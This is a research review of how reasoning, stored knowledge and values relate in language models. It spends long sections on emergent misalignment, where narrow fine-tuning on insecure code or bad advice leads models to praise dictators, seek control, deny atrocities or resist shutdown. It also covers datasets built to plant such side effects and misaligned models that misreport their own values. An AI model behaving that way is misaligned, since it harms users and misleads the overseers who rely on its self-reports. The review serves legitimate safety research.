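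Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their study, standard training often raised pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, which it sometimes lowered. The 2026 paper also gives a reason to expect this. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, the checker gives every attempt the same mark, so training has nothing to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

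*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that the useful part of a reinforcement learning update lies largely in directions that the base model's weight matrices already use. Removing the rest of the update preserved the gains in reasoning. This also fits well with the elicitation view, that training draws out abilities the base model already has, but it does not prove it, because a network can combine existing directions into a computation it could not perform before.

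The argument that training creates new abilities also depends on models combining skills they already have. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues, with theory and experiments, that training a model on small sub-tasks it can already solve lets it build long chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

For example, if a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. Even with 256 attempts, its chance of success is only about 0.02%. If training on single steps raises their reliability to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time and will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, even though it was already capable of every step before the training.

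Training on a curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems could exploit this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that such training can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. It criticizes standard training, so it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yue's finding is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems mainly makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already produce. Whether longer chains of familiar steps count as a new ability depends on whether we say that a model can already prove something if it would find the proof once in a million tries, and I doubt most people would say that.

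Either view would support the claim that knowledge and reasoning can be separated, because a right-or-wrong reward teaches facts very poorly. Each reward carries at most one bit of information, so a million attempts supply at most 125 kilobytes. Distillation instead trains a model on a teacher's full written reasoning, which can contain formulas, definitions and names as well as methods, so a distilled model that reasons better may also know more.

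### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Even if reasoning training adds no facts, it can change which facts a model is able to use. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether models make factual errors because they never stored the fact or because they fail to retrieve it. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it, with eight responses to each question.

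One of their facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and either let it continue the text or asked it a question. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either version were correct. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass four questions without the passage. Two were in the original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

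The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered directly, but only 11 or 12% when they reasoned first. Size mattered more for storage than for recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while failures of recall became more common.

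Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to store 99% of facts but know only 66% of them, even if storage and recall were equally reliable.

Some of the gap still remains under a milder standard. On questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored, compared with 74% on reversed questions. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers. The model therefore seems to have stored the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in both directions, but to have trouble producing the right name without a list.

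Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it improved recall by 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and by 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it narrowed the gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two. Across the models designed to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, but at most 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test.

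Calderon and colleagues found that thinking makes a model's answers more consistent, which counts against the idea that it only varies them so that some are right by luck. The models are also unlikely to be inferring the answers from other facts, since something like where a band played its first gig is hard to deduce from anything else. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall what it has already stored. They cite Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who identify two ways this happens. Extra tokens give the model more computation, and writing down related facts can help it recall the right one.

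This means a model reaches some of its knowledge through reasoning. A closed-book test measures both knowledge and reasoning, so a model's score on factual questions can rise after training in reasoning even if it has learned no new facts. Yang's measure, which treated the gain from a chain of thought as reasoning, would count a recovered fact about Oasis as an inference. After unlearning, a model that no longer gives a dangerous fact when asked directly might still recover it with a longer chain of thought.

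It also means that a model can store knowledge and reasoning separately even when the two are not separate in its behaviour. Improving a model's thinking changes what it can tell a user without changing the facts it stores. The evidence comes from single facts in Wikipedia, and models may more often fail to store less prominent material.

### The case for a cognitive core

If a model can reason well without storing much knowledge, most of its weights may be unnecessary for reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, envisions a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that would give up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for capability and look up facts as needed.

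Karpathy argues, in part, that memory can get in the way. For nanochat, a small program for training chatbots, he wrote a custom routine to synchronise eight chips. AI coding assistants kept trying to replace it with a standard component, and he blamed their memory of how people usually write such code. On this view, a model that remembered less would rely more on the program it was working on.

Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* adds an economic argument. Goedecke asks why a model looking for the most important email in an inbox should compute with weights that store the plot of *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. A small model could run on a phone almost for free and search for background when it needed it. To show how far small models have come, Goedecke notes that a three-billion-weight Gemma model scores about 65% on MMLU, while the original GPT-3, about 58 times larger,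 scored 44%. But MMLU tests a good deal of knowledge, so this also shows that small models have become better at storing facts.

### What three billion weights can do

The strongest evidence for a compact core comes from *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues at Sina Weibo, 2026), which proposes the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, reasoning with checkable answers relies on a limited set of reusable procedures, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, which can fit into few weights, while a model needs many weights to store the huge number of separate facts and concepts that make up broad knowledge.

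They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming. First they fine-tuned it on solutions written by stronger models, using several different solutions to each problem and discarding any with wrong answers. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science in turn.

The reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that the model could solve about half the time. Each problem had a weight of

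$$w = e^{-\gamma D(p\,\|\,0.5)}$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed and $D$ grows as $p$ moves away from one half. Before each stage, the researchers removed every problem that the current model always solved or never solved. This is the limit described in the dispute over reinforcement learning, built into the training recipe: the model practised only on problems it could already sometimes solve.

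They compared the result with other models, using published scores for most of them:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | GLM-5 (744B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME26) | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| Olympiad maths (IMO-AnswerBench) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.5 |
| Programming (OJBench) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 55.0 |
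| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 |

In mathematics, a model with three billion weights performed nearly as well as models more than 200 times larger. On new programming contests, held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, its solutions passed every hidden test in 123 of 128 attempts, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

The table supports the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. Xu and colleagues use GPQA-Diamond to test knowledge and attribute VibeThinker's lower score to its size. But Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small and scored six points higher, and Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion weights, scored 81.9, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2. VibeThinker's low score may therefore be due as much to its training, which began with a programming model and concentrated on mathematics and code, as to a limited capacity to store facts.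 GPQA-Diamond also requires a lot of reasoning, so a plain test of recall, such as TriviaQA, would have been more informative.

The two programming rows also complicate the division. Both tests have checkable answers, but VibeThinker nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 on one and trailed it by ten points on the other.

Another experiment fits the hypothesis better. Xu and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times, pick out five important claims from each attempt, and check them. They weighted each attempt's final vote by the share of its claims that passed, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim cut the weight to about a third. This removed about half of the remaining errors on the AIME26 mathematics problems, raising the score to 97.1, but only 9% of them on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, raising it to 72.9. One would expect this difference if many of the science errors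 came from missing facts, since checking a claim does little to help a model that doesn't know the answer. But the effect also varied within mathematics, and the method removed only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench.

VibeThinker shows that a small network can reason very well, but not that its reasoning improved while its knowledge stayed the same. The comparison tables leave out the base model, so we can't compare what the model knew before and after training. Much of its skill also came from larger teacher models, so a compact reasoning core might be possible only because someone first trained a large model that knew a great deal.

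### Can technique survive without its examples?

Goedecke, who wrote before VibeThinker-3B existed, doubts that anyone can remove the facts from a strong reasoner. People learn a technique from concrete cases and can apply it generally only after much practice. A chess player might learn about forks from a few games, and a doctor might learn from particular patients how to weigh a test result. Goedecke suggests that such examples may be "load-bearing" in a language model, so that removing them would remove the technique.

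A second objection draws on interpretability research at Anthropic, cited by Goedecke, which found that larger models form broader concepts. A question about dogs might activate only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large one would also have patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such concepts, and they need many weights, a core with a few billion weights would reason less well than a larger model, however its developers trained it.

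VibeThinker weakens the second objection, at least for mathematics and programming, but does little to answer the first. Its training consisted largely of worked examples, and nobody tested whether the technique remained once those examples were removed from the model. A small model may have stored thousands of worked solutions while lacking facts about bands and rivers. The curvature edit to OLMo-2 is closer to a removal test, and it preserved performance on logic but reduced it on arithmetic. Engram's lookup table improved reasoning as well as recall, which also suggests that stored content can help a model reason.

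Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for a core, because a competition problem contains nearly everything a solver needs apart from some standard methods. A historian judging whether a letter is a forgery, however, has to notice that a word, a stamp or a title is wrong for the period, and looking up every word would take far too long. Technique and factual knowledge are hard to separate in that sort of work.

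### The same questions about invented people

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much familiar facts help a model with a reasoning task. It uses 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, to build two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. In the second set, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Apart from the names, the sentences and links are the same, so a question requires the same inferences in either set.

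If $P_R$ is a model's score in the real world and $P_S$ its score in the synthetic one, the knowledge advantage is

$$\text{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

Each question in one set of 1,200 required two to four facts. One might ask who named the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The researchers tested six models and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored about 20 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one, so prior knowledge gave them an advantage of about 20 points.

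When the prompt included all the necessary documents, along with some irrelevant ones, models did as well with the invented names as with the real ones, or better. Gu and colleagues attribute the better scores to the absence of distracting memories, which fits Karpathy's complaint about coding assistants. This is good evidence that language models can combine facts about unfamiliar people and places, and that this kind of reasoning doesn't depend on stored facts about them.

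The advantage returned when the models had to find the documents themselves. A single search before answering improved scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively, compared with answering from memory. Much of the remaining gap arose because searches found the right documents less often in the invented world. The search system used a language model to index the documents, so some of the gap may come from the search system rather than the model answering the question.

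In another task, a model had to click links to get from one page to another, for instance from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. When the models could see only the links, real names gave GPT-5-mini and the Kimi models an advantage of about 30 points and the rest about 20. Letting GPT-5-mini read the pages as well reduced its advantage by only 9.3 points.

The models' written reasoning suggests that this was because their own knowledge helped them choose where to look, which a summary of the current page could not do as well. While navigating to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, one model wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini was given only links, it mentioned something from outside the visited pages in 48% of its steps.

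SynthWorlds tests whether a core can make up for missing knowledge by looking things up, and the results are discouraging. A model that knows little about a subject has to search for facts without the knowledge needed to choose which ones to search for. SynthWorlds does not test Goedecke's objection about examples, because the models had learned from real cases how to reason long before they encountered Caleb Ardent, and the invented world kept all the general knowledge, such as that cities have universities and hospitals have doctors.

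Small models seem to have further trouble with this plan. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models store less knowledge and are also less able to use outside help. When they reconsider a solution, they mostly settle on answers they could already reach instead of finding new ones. The paper treats asking for help effectively as a skill that a model has to learn. A cognitive core would therefore need training in recognising when it lacks a fact, finding that fact and using it, as well as in reasoning.

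## Narrow training that changes a model's values

Few of the experiments on editing, lookup tables and reasoning measured a model's values, but fine-tuning experiments have. They show that training on one narrow subject can change a model's behavior on many others. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

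*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

### The same code as teaching material

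Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

This control is evidence against the simple explanation that learning flawed code overwrites weights that also support good conduct. If that explanation were right, the teaching version should do about as much harm, because it contains almost the same code and would overwrite almost the same weights. The main difference is what the answers imply about their author. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's website is careless or malicious, while one who supplies it for a lesson is doing what the teacher wanted. A model can therefore learn much the same content with or without a large change in its values.

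*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a technique called inoculation prompting, which uses the same idea. The developer rewrites the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code. The training answers stay the same, but the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

The control gave less clear results in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each dataset, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the teaching versions 4.5 to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, the effect of the first training step on the probability of misaligned answers, and it was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. Framing may protect values less reliably than the GPT-4o result suggests.

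The harm from insecure code itself is easier to reproduce. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, compared it with secure code in four larger models, using alignment scores out of 100:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
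| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also cost the Qwen models 5 to 11 points, so part of their decline probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

Training on data other than code can also misalign a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance misaligned it even more than training it on insecure code. They got a similar effect in the reasoning model o3-mini by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward carries very little information, so this training could hardly have taught the model a whole malicious character from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

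### Harmless facts that change a model's outlook

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported similar shifts from training data that contained nothing harmful. In one experiment, they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it then behaved in other ways as if it were in the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of U.S. states as 38, which was last true in 1889.

Another dataset consisted of innocuous biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, none of which identifies him on its own. Berczi, Kim and colleagues repeated this experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. The model gave Hitler's details in 71% of its answers to questions about its name, parents and birth after two passes through the data, and in 99% after five.

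They also put the facts in a prompt, without changing any weights. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after roughly six facts. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, one of which asked what it would do as ruler of the world. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from 91 to 74, partly because many of those questions give the persona little to respond to.

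Berczi and colleagues model the change as an accumulation of evidence about who is speaking:

$$\log O(\text{persona}\mid\text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \Delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

where $O$ is the odds that the speaker is that persona. Suppose the odds of Hitler against an AI assistant start at one in a million, and each fact is ten times likelier to come from him. Five facts bring the odds to 1 in 10, six make them even, and seven raise them to 10 to 1. The model's identity can therefore switch within a few facts, even though none of them mentions politics.

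Fine-tuning and prompting don't always have the same effect, though. The bird names had essentially no effect in prompts, even with 90 examples. More training also made fine-tuned personas harder to undo. Adding ordinary AI-assistant answers to the prompt recovered 68% of GPT-4.1's lost alignment after two passes of training but only 14% after five.

These experiments are the closest test of whether adding facts can change values, and they show that it can. But the examples also cast the assistant as the person described, by having it answer questions like "Where were you born?" in the first person. A third-person biography would contain the same facts without giving the assistant that role. Berczi and colleagues did not compare the two formats, and that comparison would be more informative for a developer who wants to add knowledge.

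Third-person statements can still change a model's behavior if they describe the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An election result has no such link to the assistant unless the training examples show the assistant gloating about it.

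It can be hard to tell in advance which data will have side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to build 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary training data but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who examined 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier model.

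Ye and colleagues searched for such datasets and counted fairly small effects, so their total doesn't show how often an ordinary update would cause problems. They do report an accidental case, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest.

### What kind of character would write this?

Marks and colleagues explain these results with the persona selection model. To predict text, a base model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. Further training on an answer makes the assistant more like the kind of person who would plausibly give that answer to that request. Someone who plants security flaws is more likely than average to wish people harm, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth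 century.

If fine-tuning selects among characters that a model has already learned, its effect should depend on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some pre-training checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations that the test questions produced before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it. Both findings fit the persona account, but the starting weights could also matter under other explanations.

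Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, then tested what each one did. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature because it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

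OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active after harmful fine-tuning, and that reactivating certain ones can realign the model.

The change is also easy to reverse in some cases. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. As with unlearned facts, this quick recovery suggests that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed the model's good behaviour without erasing it. But some other misaligned behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

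### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after harmful training. Nadaf's July 2026 study gives stronger causal evidence for a pre-existing persona, because it fixed the relevant directions before any such training. The method has four steps:

1. Have Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a response under a neutral prompt.
2. Run that exact response through the model twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the same speaker as careful.
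3. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The words of the response are identical, so the difference reflects the description of the speaker.
4. Keep the four directions that best account for these differences across many examples.

Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. On a scale where 1 means identical, the resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. The subspaces Nadaf found also lay mostly outside a subspace for writing style.

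If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

removes it from an activation vector $h$, much as AlphaEdit's projection removes directions from a change to the weights. Nadaf applied this to the activations on every forward pass while fine-tuning the model on narrow bad advice, and compared the result with several other interventions:

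| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.5% | 27.7% with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Add the subspace to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% in the original model |
| Remove the subspace from weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with unfiltered updates |

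Adding more of the subspace produced more misalignment, while a random vector of the same length produced none. At least in this model, directions that existed before harmful training can produce broad misalignment, and training without them prevents it.

The last result is surprising, but it may have happened because existing weights already write to the subspace. Even if training can't change how a matrix writes there, it can change the matrix's input by adjusting earlier layers. Directions in the activations therefore don't identify which weights to protect. Editing the weights afterwards didn't work either. Nadaf projected the subspace out of some of them, but the same amount of steering brought the misaligned behaviour back.

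Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed misalignment or the ability to represent any bad character. The same model could still learn from harmless data, but Nadaf did not measure its general knowledge or reasoning.

The effect also depends on when the subspace is removed. Removing it only while an already misaligned model was answering eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, so the subspace may not be the only route by which trained misalignment affects behaviour. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already gone through post-training, so nobody knows whether it came from pre-training or from learning to act as an assistant.

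### One bad character, or a less reliable cast?

According to the persona account, harmful training replaces a good character with a bad one. Costa and Vicente argue that it also damages the model's ability to portray characters, which they call persona-model collapse. They asked each model to answer 30 questions about morality as 100 different people, ten times per question. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose an end of the scale in 19% of its answers. The share was 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

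The characters also became less consistent. A measure of agreement between repeated answers fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of this instability seems to come from fine-tuning itself. The shift towards extreme answers is better evidence of an effect specific to insecure code, and it also appeared when GPT-4o answered a personality questionnaire. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after insecure code than after secure code. This kind of damage could occur alongside a shift towards a worse character.

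None of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, the broad exam. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore change values a great deal while leaving stored knowledge largely intact. However, the test used only 228 questions, so it could have missed a loss of a few points.

If narrow training gives a model a single bad character, the model should also describe itself in a way that matches its conduct. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets. They asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned AI or a misaligned one, and measured how often at least one of ten answers to a question was harmful.

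| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, bad medical advice, extreme sports | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answers, it recognised 97% of the harmless ones but only 14% of the very harmful ones. Models in the last three rows did rate themselves somewhat less aligned than the original did, but asking such a model about its values would still give a badly misleading result.

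In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful conduct and self-assessment, which could help explain how a model's self-assessment can fail to match its conduct. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different kinds of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The evidence fits a group of related dispositions better than a single, consistently evil persona.

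### When fewer refusals in one domain spread to others

So far the narrow training has added something to the model. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried removing something instead. They collected a model's refusals in one domain and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They did this for cybersecurity and for a category they called safety, then measured refusals in several domains:

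| Model | Refusals unlearned | Safety | Cybersecurity | Bias | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 94.0% | 67.0% | 96.5% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity | 64.0% | 6.0% | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Safety | 36.6% | 10.0% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 98.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cybersecurity | 91.0% | 10.0% | 94.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 18.3% | 13.0% | 62.0% | 10.5% |

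The effects of unlearning safety refusals spread much further than those of unlearning cybersecurity refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues found a matching pattern in Mistral's activations before unlearning, where the safety direction overlapped with the directions for every other domain, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with the safety direction.

They call the spread emergent misalignment, but Qwen's case may be milder. After safety unlearning, the model also refused far fewer harmless requests (last column), so it may have become less inclined to refuse requests of any kind without becoming malicious. "Safety" is also a very broad target for a supposedly narrow intervention.

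When the researchers added examples of refusals from the affected domains to the training, Mistral's refusal rate recovered fully on cybersecurity, to 69.5%, but reached only 56.5% on bias. Unlearning safety refusals this way barely changed MMLU scores, though the researchers had chosen stopping points at which the loss on part of that test was small. The experiment shows that dispositions in different domains are entangled, but it does not show that unlearning facts changes values, because the training targeted refusals.

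### Why a shared direction makes values harder to isolate

Narrow training may spread to other topics because a model's values lie along a low-dimensional direction, the same property that might seem to make them easy to separate from everything else. Suppose the harmfulness of a model's answers on topic $i$ is $s + t_i$, where $s$ is a disposition shared by all topics and $t_i$ applies only to that one. Suppose also that training on bad medical advice raises the total for medicine by 1. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero, does this by raising $s$ and the medical term by 0.5 each, so answers on every other topic also become more harmful by 0.5. If training instead raises the total by 1 on each of four topics, $s$ rises to 0.8.

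Nadaf found some support for the second prediction. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains shifted probability towards misaligned answers more than the combined effects of training on each domain separately would explain. The model also gave misaligned answers more often (26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains), but that difference was not statistically reliable.

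Developers may be able to limit the spread by choosing which layers to train. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one domain and measured how often they gave it in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates inside and outside the training domain, the results roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

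where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening the lesson. Training only three late layers made the line flatter. For medical training tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope $\beta$ was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. If both lines had $\alpha = -1$, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 26% of the time with late-layer training and 36% with early-layer training. This did not work for excessive flattery, which spread about equally whichever layers the researchers trained.

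Nadaf's subspace shows that a model's character can vary while the text it is processing stays the same. This is a form of representational separation, but learning new facts could still change that character. A direct test would fine-tune a model on neutral documents with the persona subspace removed, then check whether it had learned the facts and kept its values. Even if it did both, the subspace was built from the contrast between reckless and careful speakers, so it might not capture every change in outlook. For example, a model that had started to answer like someone from 1880 could have shifted along a different direction.

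## Whether beliefs and values move together

A model that answers like someone from 1880 might also treat the science of 1880 as true, or it might only be playing a part. If changing a model's character also changes what it treats as true, anyone who adjusts its values also has to check its beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured how far several kinds of training change what a model treats as true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested for an influence in the other direction, asking whether a model becomes misaligned when it learns to give answers it believes are false.

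### What a model playing Darwin treats as true

Charles Darwin would have accepted that an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if a model playing Darwin represents only the aether claim as truer than before, it has not simply become more tolerant of falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues collected 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters, including ten historical figures.

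They trained a linear probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, then rescaled its scores. If $p(s)$ is the raw score for statement $s$, and $m_F$ and $m_T$ are the average scores for false and true statements, then

$$z(s) = \frac{p(s)-m_F}{m_T-m_F}, \qquad \text{lift}(s) = z_{\text{after}}(s)-z_{\text{before}}(s)$$

A lift of 0.25 moves a claim a quarter of the way from a typical falsehood to a typical truth.

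They also adapted two behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues. In both, they wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

The main comparison covers three kinds of training:

- Character fine-tuning uses 300 answers written in the character's voice.
- Open character training starts from a short description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.
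- Emergent misalignment comes from training on bad medical advice.

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Lift for false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts are not strictly comparable. The 0.12 is the lift for claims the character would believe minus the lift for falsehoods it would reject. It was measured at layer 30, where the original probe could not tell true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe did work and the researchers also tested the misaligned model, this difference was 0.20 for open character training and −0.03 for character fine-tuning. The order of the three methods is therefore more reliable than the exact numbers.

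Character fine-tuning greatly changed how the models spoke, and they answered 98% of questions about their identity in character. Yet when a user challenged the claim about the aether, the model playing Darwin said it was not a physicist and withdrew the claim. Darwin's character description called for modesty, so backing down could have been part of the role. But the models did not give in to every challenge. Across the 15 characters, they defended 65% of the claims that were both true and accepted at the time.

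Open character training went further. It also made Llama deny modern truths more often than the original model did, by 37.5 percentage points.

The misaligned model was trained on medical advice, but its largest shifts were in claims about history. Statements denying atrocities such as the Holocaust rose by 0.29 and statements praising those responsible rose by 0.27, while neutral factual claims rose by only 0.01. The same two categories shifted most in Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3 8B. Praise for a dictator mixes belief with values, but whether the Holocaust happened is a question of fact, so the training seems to have changed belief content well outside medicine.

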